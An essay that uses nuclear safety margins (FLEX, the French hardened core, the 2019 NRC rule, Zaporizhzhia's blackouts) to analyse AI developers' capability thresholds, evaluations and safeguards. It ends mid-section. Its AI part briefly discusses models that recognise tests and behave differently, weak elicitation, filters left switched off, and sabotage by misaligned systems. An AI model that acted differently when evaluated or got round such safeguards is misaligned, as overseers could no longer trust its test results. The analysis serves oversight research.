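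Some hazards have no single scale. The severity of an aircraft crash depends on the aircraft's mass, speed and fuel and on where it hits, so engineers sort aircraft into weight categories and can describe the margin as the next heavier category the plant would survive. For some human-caused events, regulators specify a scenario without assigning it a frequency, and the plant either meets the conditions for that scenario or doesn't. Attacks on an AI model's safeguards seem closer to these human-caused events than to an earthquake.

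### Time and layers

Engineers can estimate coping time without forecasting the hazard. The useful margin is the coping time minus the time staff need to get a countermeasure working. A reactor that can last four hours has a margin of one hour if staff need three hours to connect a pump, and no margin if they need five.

A blackout starts several time limits at once. The fuel heats up and the batteries drain. ENSREG also lists the seals on the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water, which typically last several hours without cooling, and the loss of ventilation, which can make equipment overheat after several hours. The earliest limit that matters for cooling sets the coping time, so a bigger battery may not extend it if a seal fails first.

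Warning adds time before the event. Forecasters can often predict a river flood or a hurricane hours ahead, but a tornado comes with minutes of warning or less. The IAEA's safety guide on external events other than earthquakes includes warning time among the factors to consider when deciding how much margin is adequate.

Counting layers of backup equipment is the crudest measure. ENSREG describes a scale, used by some countries, that runs from no spare equipment, to enough to survive one failure, to "n+2", which means two more units than the task needs. Countries also considered diversity, which means using different kinds of equipment to do the same job.

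Common cause failures can make the count misleading. Suppose a plant has three emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flood disables all three, the chance of losing them all is about 100 times higher, and adding a fourth generator beside them would barely reduce it.

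The IAEA warns that the standard design rule, which requires a safety system to still work after any single failure, covers only random failures. Strong shaking can disable a system and its backup together. The load margin and the number of layers are therefore connected. The IAEA wants the equipment that limits a severe accident to have a higher HCLPF capacity than the equipment that prevents one. Otherwise, a single earthquake could plausibly disable both.

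### What the rules require

The IAEA's design requirements for nuclear power plants, SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1), have explicitly addressed cliff edges since 2016. The IAEA's guide quotes them as requiring "an adequate margin" to protect important equipment against the hazards considered in a plant's design "and to avoid cliff edge effects". The control room and the equipment that ultimately prevents an early or large release of radioactive material must also have an adequate margin for natural hazards worse than those in the design, and the plant must still be able to remove its heat in such conditions. Each country decides how to apply these standards to plants built under older rules.

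The guide advises designers to work out the value at which a cliff edge occurs, using realistic rather than cautious assumptions, and then to show an adequate margin to that value. It lists reasons for particular care, including little experience with a hazard and the chance that one event disables many systems. But it gives no general figure for an adequate margin.

The IAEA acknowledges that applying the requirements in practice "stumbles" on this point. It proposes calling a margin adequate if, with that margin, the plant meets the regulator's goal for the frequency of failure. That is sensible for earthquakes, but for floods it depends on the frequency estimate, which is the least reliable part of the analysis.

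European regulators had faced the same problem in 2012. ENSREG recommended upgrading every plant to withstand at least a once-in-10,000-years event, with a minimum design earthquake of 0.1 g. It also asked WENRA to write common guidance on natural hazards, margins beyond the design basis and cliff-edge effects.

The IAEA plans to revise its guide on external events, partly because of climate change (IAEA, 2025). Climate change also makes old weather records less reliable for estimating future floods.

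## What did plants add for events worse than they were designed for?

After Fukushima, plant operators added coping measures, meaning equipment, staff and plans for limiting harm once the designed protections have failed. American operators mainly bought pumps and generators that staff can move to where they are needed. The French operator, EDF, focused more on fixed equipment strong enough to survive a much larger earthquake or flood, backed by a national response team. Both approaches assume, as the stress tests did, that the designed protections have failed, but they differ in what has to survive the event and how much people have to do afterwards.

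### FLEX and its three phases

On 12 March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every American nuclear power plant to prepare for losing its installed sources of alternating current for an indefinite period. Plants had to be able to keep cooling the reactor cores and used fuel, and to protect the containment. The industry calls its programme for doing this FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies".

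The NRC did not ask operators to predict the event, and an AI developer preparing for failed safeguards could skip the prediction too. As the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) explains, events beyond the design basis have no upper bound, so operators deal with the uncertainty by assuming a badly damaged plant. In the assumed state, the whole site has lost alternating current and normal access to the sea, river or lake that takes away its heat. Operators then respond in three phases:

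1. **Installed equipment.** Staff keep the fuel cool with what still works, typically a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, and use batteries for instruments and valves. They switch off less important loads so that the batteries last longer.
2. **Portable equipment on site.** Staff bring diesel-driven pumps and generators out of storage and connect them.
3. **Equipment from outside.** Two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold further pumps and generators and aim to deliver them to any plant within about 24 hours.

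The equipment for each phase has to be working before the previous phase's equipment runs out. Suppose the steam-driven pump and batteries last 8 hours, and staff need 5 hours to get a portable generator running, which leaves a margin of 3 hours. If the generator has fuel for 72 hours, it can run until hour 77. If the depot's equipment is working by hour 30, the second margin is 47 hours. But if debris delays connecting the generator by 4 hours, the batteries run out an hour before it is ready, and the longer second margin doesn't help.

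Reactors with passive cooling can do without one of the phases. The NRC accepted that the AP1000, the design used for two newer reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, doesn't need the second phase.

Some commenters on the NRC's draft rule wanted operators to assume that the batteries had failed as well, as they did at Units 1 and 2 of Fukushima Daiichi. The NRC compromised. Operators may assume working batteries when they calculate their timings, but they also need a fallback in case the batteries fail. Staff would run the steam-driven pump by hand at the pump itself, and would read instruments with portable multimeters at points that don't depend on other electrical equipment. The NRC concedes that many types of sensor need something more specialised than a multimeter. Even so, this fallback is much better than wiring car batteries into the control panels, as staff did at Fukushima.

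Portable pumps also have to connect to the plant, so operators install pipe fittings and electrical sockets in advance where staff can attach hoses and cables. Industry guidance calls for an alternative connection in case staff can't reach the first, and for one more set of the main equipment than the site has reactors. The storage building has to be close enough to reach quickly but must not fail in the same event as the reactor's own systems. The NRC also points out that a larger pump delivers more water but burns its fuel faster.

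### The French hardened core

The French regulator, ASN, concluded in 2012 that each plant needed a "hardened core", a limited set of equipment and arrangements that should keep working in an event far worse than the plant was designed for. It should allow staff to prevent fuel from melting, avoid large radioactive releases if it melts anyway, and manage the emergency.

In 2014 ASN required the hardened core to survive shaking at least 50% stronger than the site's design earthquake, and at least as strong as an earthquake expected once in 20,000 years. The main additions are an extra diesel generator in its own reinforced building for each reactor, an additional source of cooling water, and an emergency centre that can survive the same event.

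EDF also set up a rapid-response force called FARN, from its French initials. Around 300 people are based at four plants, with their own vehicles, pumps and generators. The first crews should reach a damaged site within about 12 hours and have equipment working within 24. Like FLEX, FARN needs connection points, stored equipment and practice, but its crews come from outside the plant, so they will not have just lived through the disaster.

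EDF had installed the extra generators across its operating reactors by the early 2020s. The rest of the hardened core has taken much longer because EDF is fitting it during the reactors' fourth ten-yearly safety reviews, which began with its oldest reactors in 2019 and reach the larger ones later. In 2026, fifteen years after the accident, the programme was still unfinished. American operators had largely completed FLEX by 2019. Portable equipment is much quicker to put in place, which matters if a large earthquake or flood comes before slower upgrades are finished.

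### From the 2012 order to 10 CFR 50.155

An order binds only the plants that receive it, so the NRC began turning the 2012 requirements into a general regulation, which is now section 50.155 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.155).

In July 2011 an NRC task force recommended a minimum coping time of 8 hours, followed by equipment and training to cope for 72 hours. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to adopt those figures. The regulation instead requires plants to keep up cooling indefinitely, or until they no longer need the emergency strategies, with outside help if necessary. That seems better than setting a number of hours, because 72 hours would have been slightly too short for Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi.

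The NRC published a proposed rule in November 2015. A year later its staff sent the commissioners a final draft, which still required plants, according to the NRC staff paper, to consider re-evaluated earthquake and flood hazards in their strategies. In January 2019 the commissioners approved a shorter version by three votes to two, along party lines. The final rule kept the blackout strategies, the training of staff, the instruments for measuring water levels in used-fuel pools, and older plans, first ordered in 2002, for explosions or fires that destroy large areas of a plant. It left out several things that the proposal had contained:

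- protection of the equipment against re-evaluated floods and earthquakes
- drills or exercises
- staffing, communications and a defined chain of command
- a way to estimate radioactive releases from several reactors and fuel pools at once
- integration of the new strategies with existing emergency procedures

Most of these survived in guidance or as voluntary practice. The NRC cited its Backfit Rule, which restricts new demands on existing plants, as the main reason for removing them. Under the rule, the NRC has to show that a change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost, unless the change is necessary for adequate protection of the public. The NRC concluded that the 2012 order already gave adequate protection and that turning guidance into law would add little.

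This argument is reasonable for drills and staffing, as long as operators keep following the guidance. It is less convincing for floods and earthquakes, where the omission changes what the equipment has to survive.

### Does the equipment have to survive the larger flood?

In 2012 the NRC had also asked operators to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current data and methods. Power Magazine's *NRC Greenlights Final Rule Governing Nuclear Plant Mitigation of Severe Events* reports that the NRC told 33 plants to study their seismic risk because their recalculated earthquake hazard exceeded their design basis.

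Under the final rule, operators must give their coping equipment reasonable protection only against natural events "equivalent in magnitude" to those in the plant's design basis. Suppose a plant has a design flood of 5 m, a re-evaluated flood of 7 m, and an opening into its switchgear room at 6 m. Its portable generators are in a shed that stays dry in floods up to 5.5 m. A 6.5 m flood would cause a blackout and also flood the generators meant for use in one, even though the plant could be complying with the rule.

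The NRC gave three reasons for accepting this. The new flood estimates came from methods meant for licensing new reactors, and the agency thought existing plants did not need to meet that standard. The original estimates already included some margin because they used cautious assumptions. The NRC could also still require changes at individual plants, and operators could choose to plan for the higher hazards. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the commission's majority also argued that its 2015 internal instruction to staff was no basis for a binding requirement.

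Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenting commissioners, called the decision "a complete U-turn". In a May 2019 letter to senators, released by the NRC (2019), he wrote that the commission had repeatedly and unanimously found protection against the updated hazards necessary, and that changes at individual plants were never meant to replace the general rule. He added that many of the earlier flood estimates were decades old and did not account for climate change. He also said that no one who commented on the proposal had questioned the need for the requirement. The NRC's summary of the comments mostly supports him, since it describes requests for more flexibility in how to meet the requirement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) made much the same criticism.

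Cost does not settle the matter in the majority's favour either. Exchange Monitor gives an estimated cost of $1.7 million per site for the draft rule and about $110,000 for the final one. It also quotes the head of the industry's trade association saying that plants had added more than $4 billion of equipment for extreme events. That is about $60 million per site, based on the roughly 65 sites implied by the NRC's cost figures. The draft's extra cost was therefore under 3% of what operators had already spent, although the estimate may not include every physical change that a higher flood would have required.

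Baran has the better argument on safety. The main purpose of coping equipment is to work when the design basis turns out to be wrong, yet the rule ties the equipment's protection to that same design basis. The French requirement is closer to the IAEA's advice to make the last line of equipment stronger than the one before it, while the American rule allows both lines to fail at the same hazard level. Individual plants may be much better protected than the rule requires, depending on the site and the operator's choices.

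The 2019 wording was still in force on 10 July 2026, according to eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, the US government's online text of the regulation. On 1 July, the NRC had proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to plant licensing in decades. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would add formal definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" and focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

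Those definitions could matter for later decisions about coping measures. If an event has to look credible before anyone prepares for it, operators could repeat TEPCO's mistake with its 15 m estimate. The NRC may also be willing to drop other requirements of this kind. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* describes how the NRC proposed an expiry date for its rule on aircraft impacts in December 2025.

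### Can people do the work in a disaster?

Portable equipment does nothing until people fetch, connect and start it. They may have to do this in the dark, among debris or floodwater, with several reactors in trouble and no news of their families. This reliance on people is the main objection to FLEX, and it also applies to the French force, though less to the fixed generators.

Small chances of error add up quickly when a strategy needs several actions. Suppose it needs five, and staff have a 98% chance of completing each one. If the actions are independent, the whole strategy works about 90% of the time. If stress and damage reduce the chance to 90% per action, it works only 59% of the time. But if staff have time to retry any action that fails, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 95%. Extra coping time therefore helps even when the planned work would fit into a shorter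 period.

The NRC replies that every operating plant has checked that its staff could complete the urgent actions within the time limits set by the plant's own heat calculations. Crews carried out timed drills in control-room simulators and walked through the tasks outside. These checks are useful because they would reveal a plan that needs six hours when only four are available, but they are weaker evidence of how the same crew would perform after a major earthquake.

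Practice is also infrequent. The guidance asks for a drill every eight years, which the NRC defended partly on the grounds that it matches the cycle for other emergency exercises. One commenter wanted a drill at least every three years and warned that skills would decline between drills, and another suggested one every year or two. They were probably right to want more frequent drills, because a single drill is unlikely to involve all of a plant's shift crews, and some staff could go many years with classroom training but no full rehearsal.

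At Fukushima, workers improvised a power line to Unit 5, but operators at Unit 3 shut down a working cooling system and could not replace it. Prepared equipment and connection points would have made the power line easier to set up and might have allowed the Unit 3 operators to restore cooling.

### How reliable is the equipment?

Extended blackouts are rare, so there is little direct experience of how FLEX performs in one. The NRC accepts less assurance for portable equipment than for a plant's main safety systems, and doesn't hold it to the same strict quality and testing standards. Equipment that serves only the 2019 rule also falls outside the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires operators to monitor whether their maintenance keeps important equipment working. Operators must still maintain this equipment, but the exclusion removes one of the usual sources of reliability data.

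The lower standard is defensible for a last resort, and a spare set helps. But a portable generator may not start as reliably as an installed one, and a spare offers little protection against problems that affect every set, such as bad fuel or a blocked road.

### Zaporizhzhia

The longest real test of a plant cut off from its surroundings is taking place at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. The six-reactor plant is on the front line of the war, and Russian forces have controlled it since March 2022. It has lost grid power and its normal source of cooling water, the two losses that the American rule requires operators to assume, but its own generators have kept working.

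On 6 June 2023 a dam downstream of the Zaporizhzhia plant collapsed, and the reservoir that supplied the plant lost much of its water. World Nuclear News' *Groundwater extraction begins at Zaporizhzhia* describes the first new well, which produced about 20 cubic metres an hour. The IAEA later reported that ten wells were producing more than 200 cubic metres an hour and that an eleventh was planned to bring the total to around 250, enough to cool the shut-down reactors and used fuel.

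A separate channel, which supplies cooling water to equipment such as the main transformers, needed more work. Ukrainska Pravda (2025) reported that in September 2025 staff were using mobile pumps to fill it from the plant's cooling pond. A new dam then helped keep its water level at about 14 m. The IAEA's *Update 311* puts this only 2 m above the level at which the pumps that draw from the channel would stop working, so the margin to this cliff edge is known.

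The power supply has failed far more often. Before the war the plant had ten high-voltage lines available, according to the IAEA's *Update 252* (2024), and by late 2024 it had two. In 2026 it depended on a single line. It lost all grid power for the tenth time in September 2025 and for the 28th time in November 2026, so 18 of the 28 losses came in the last 14 months of that period. Three of them lasted more than a week:

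| Loss of grid power | Duration | State of the emergency generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23 September to 23 October 2025 | one month | 8 running, 9 on standby and 3 in maintenance after the first week |
| 20 August to 7 September 2026 | 18 days | fuel reserves falling, with a station blackout possible |
| 25 November to 5 December 2026 | about 10 days | 4 started, 2 later shut down to save fuel |

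Zaporizhzhia's emergency generators have worked well. They started automatically, and in 2025 staff rotated them so that they could service the idle ones, as UN News' *Ukraine* (2025) describes. But these generators were installed as part of the plant's original protection, so Zaporizhzhia is better evidence for having many fixed generators than for having portable ones.

Ukraine had also added six mobile generators after Fukushima. When IAEA staff watched tests at the plant in 2025, four of the six were connected to reactor units and two were in use off site, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA experts see tests of generators at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*. Three newer generators stood beside the turbine buildings but would add very little coping time until they were connected.

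The Zaporizhzhia plant has about 20 emergency generators, but they all need diesel, so none of them would work if it ran out. Because of the fighting, a delivery planned for May 2026 had not arrived when the grid failed in August. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* reports that staff brought in several dozen tonnes from nearby stores. Even so, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned of a possible station blackout, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026).

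In November staff took more drastic steps to save fuel, turning off the heating on site and stopping all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors. They restarted pumps from time to time to keep temperatures within limits. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant had enough diesel for more than ten days with two generators running. Grid power returned on 5 December, after ten and a half days, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid*.

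FLEX's third phase relies on outside help. At Zaporizhzhia, fighting has repeatedly kept that help away. During the 2025 outage, the plant had the people and spare parts to repair the line, but crews could not reach it safely. Nuclear Engineering International's *Power restored to ZNPP* reports that repairs made under a local ceasefire, which the IAEA negotiated, ended that outage. Ceasefires also allowed the repairs in September and December 2026.

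The plant could wait for them because its reactors had been shut down for years and their fuel gave off little heat. For the same reason, staff could stop the cooling pumps for a while. An operating reactor that lost all power would have had only the few hours that the stress tests found.

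## How do AI capability thresholds work, and what do they take for granted?

Developers set capability thresholds in advance, as nuclear operators do with a design-basis flood, but a model's capabilities are much harder to measure than a water level. By early 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first policy based on such thresholds, could not always tell whether its models had passed its own thresholds.

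### From a threat model to a safeguard

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since. The usual steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types:

1. The developer describes a threat model, meaning a way in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Here, someone with an undergraduate science degree uses the model's help to make and deploy a weapon.
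2. It sets a threshold. For Anthropic, that is a model that can significantly help such people cause catastrophic damage.
3. Its staff and outside experts test the model, for example by setting it laboratory questions or comparing what people achieve with and without it.
4. If the model passes the threshold, the developer applies stronger safeguards. Anthropic's include classifiers (separate models that screen requests and answers), limits on who can use the model without them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and tighter security for the weights.

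Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment. It named its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary set, and ASL-3 is the stricter one just described.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow similar steps but define different levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before release. It is "Critical" if it could open up new routes, and OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also deals with models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests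 to flag models before they reach these levels.

Several laws now require something similar. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, and New York's RAISE Act does much the same. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice calls for them to define risk levels in advance, with a safety margin. All three laws largely let developers choose the levels.

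### The design basis of a framework

Developers make the choices that correspond to a design basis in several places, at least once in a footnote.

The list of harms matters most, because nobody sets a threshold for a danger that isn't on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems in positions where they could commit serious sabotage, and for automated research. Anthropic explained in its February 2026 risk report that it concentrates on a few especially salient catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund note that that month's policy revision removed radiological and nuclear risks and all mention of cyber operations, without giving a reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are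 not catastrophic enough, but still finds it odd to leave them out. OpenAI and Google DeepMind include them, so an ability can be within one company's design basis but not another's.

Developers also decide which attackers to defend against. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards against misuse mainly to stop people with fairly modest resources and expertise. In May 2025, the month it activated them, it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons scenario depends on large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one. That argument about likelihood is defensible, but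 the stress tests told operators to set such arguments aside. If an insider did steal the weights and post them online, large numbers of people would have an unguarded model.

The tests have to bring out the most a model can do, or a dangerous model will look safe. Anthropic (2026) lists its own lapses from its policy's first year on the policy's update page. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before answering or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff did not design the tests to establish the sixfold scaling buffer the policy then required. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because, it said, the science of testing couldn't support a precise figure. Models that recognise a test and behave differently in it are a newer problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists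 this among its limitations, along with the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

A safeguard can also do well in testing but be missing where it is needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for those chats for eleven months, which Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively worsened its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the added danger may have been slight. But testing the filters by attacking them would not have exposed the gap, because they weren't running on those chats.

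Anthropic has got better at finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met a goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It set the goal because it might later face more sophisticated attackers than its existing tests, including the reward programme, could simulate.

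Nearly all of this depends on the developer keeping the weights secure, since anyone who has them can run the model without the filters. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of weight security. Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 for its higher thresholds, which is meant to stop theft by states, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own. RAND describes level 5, which would stop the most capable states' top-priority operations, as "currently not possible".

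The assumption about testing is the most dangerous one to get wrong. If the tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer has no reason to apply the stricter classifiers, access limits or security, so all of them are missing at once. At Fukushima Daiichi, one flood similarly disabled several levels of defence that were supposed to be independent.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined until staff knew more. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

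Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had passed the weapons threshold, though it had not established this. Anthropic says this part of the policy worked, in that the requirement led staff to build better classifiers and the company could afford them.

The thresholds themselves worked less well. When it released version 3.0 in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

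Anthropic had the same trouble with its threshold for AI research, which was then the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but added that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had already published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which covered much of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

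METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's case that this model posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too coarse to show much, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but its report did not give outsiders enough evidence to know that.

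### Critics and defenders of the 2026 revision

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, the two are close, and Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. They differ most for automated research. Version 3.0 recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users and thieves backed by a leading state could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself mainly plans to do security research, monitor its internal AI development closely, test its models' behaviour, and publish reports.

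The revision also removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It instead promised a Risk Report every three to six months and a public list of nonbinding safety goals.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company attracts much less attention by publishing a report that admits high risk than by breaking a promise to pause. They also worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

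In its defence, they point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. (OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause.) Keeping a promise that the company was unlikely to honour would have misled people. They also report Anthropic's argument that if crossing a threshold means a pause, a developer has a reason not to notice that it has crossed.

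The point about incentives seems to me the strongest part of the defence, and later events give it some support.

In November 2026 Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold had been met, although it had not yet observed the progress that the threshold describes. Meeting the threshold no longer implied a pause, which may have made the declaration easier but also means that Anthropic has to do less as a result.

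Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The condition about competitors may seldom be met. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

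### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic has reworded its AI research threshold several times:

| Date | What would meet the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
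| April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as distinct from researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | The same doubling, but only if the overall pace is rising and likely to rise further |

The current version has an alternative test, which is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as developers would normally make in two. Suppose they normally gain a factor of 9 a year, with a factor of 3 from more computing power multiplied by a factor of 3 from more efficient methods. Doubling the rate would then mean gaining a factor of about 81 in a year.

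The April clarification made a large difference, as a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows. Better methods are only one source of progress, so they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's very uncertain estimate of the required labour speedup to about ten times. Anthropic would therefore have doubled its researchers' productivity well before it doubled its rate of progress.

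In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was still below a factor of 2. METR read the private version of the same report and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic conceded in the private report that the true figure might exceed 2.

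METR also made its own estimate that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Readers can't check much of the basis for this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

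Four days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, since it applies if Anthropic either observes or expects the doubling. The day before the filing, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

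Counting expectations makes sense because by the time tests show that models are improving faster, the research behind the improvement is over. In October Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it kept its forecasts, along with other material, out of METR's public report.

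### A blurred line, or a margin?

As far as measurement goes, an ambiguous threshold doesn't seem to work as a sharp line. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, and nobody has shown that anything in particular changes at exactly 2. Anthropic chose 2 to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and it admits that this has been hard to pin down.

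A capability threshold is an estimate of where danger begins. Even if that estimate is uncertain, there could still be a cliff edge, a point nobody has located where the danger rises abruptly. TEPCO had doubts about its tsunami estimate, but the edge at ground level was just as sharp.

Acting early under doubt can also be read as a margin. TEPCO treated doubt as a reason to wait, whereas Anthropic treated it as a reason to activate ASL-3. The size of the margin depends on how much doubt is enough to trigger action. METR's estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If every such estimate were equally uncertain, a developer that acted as soon as it couldn't rule out a doubling would act when its best estimate reached about 1.3. A developer that relied on its best estimate would act at 2, and one that waited for near certainty would act at about 3. Under the first rule,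 greater uncertainty makes the developer act earlier, just as it lowers the HCLPF capacity of a nuclear plant.

Early action helps only if the developer has measures ready to take. In May 2025 Anthropic had classifiers and security controls that it could switch on. For automated research, it has a programme of work that is partly unfinished. It is also unclear whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires one when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold, and the November determination did not name such a model. METR has carried out its reviews so far without that requirement applying.

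Anthropic did take larger precautions that month. Lotz reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment, and that it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. These steps look like useful margin because they give staff time before the safeguards have to work. But they were voluntary, and Amodei attributed the training delay to security and alignment, so they are weak evidence that the threshold itself triggers anything.

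*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism of the company from AI safety researchers and campaigners who had once been its closest allies. Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause, which is weak evidence that a short delay need not be commercially ruinous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing it through legislation.

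Legislation matters here because a margin that one developer adds does not apply to a competitor's model. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But it found that its uncertainty, though reason enough to strengthen its own safeguards, was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

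## Can a model's capabilities jump past a threshold between tests?

A capability threshold works only if the developer notices when a model is near it or has just passed it. Developers do most of their testing when they have a new model, and Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is probably the best-documented case of a gain too large for that schedule. It was far better than the company's previous best model at turning software flaws into working attacks. Anthropic noticed this before release and withheld the model from the public, but its scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks and did not require it to withhold the model.

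### Why a test score can rise suddenly

Suppose one model fails nearly every attempt at a dangerous task and its successor usually succeeds. This could happen for several reasons:

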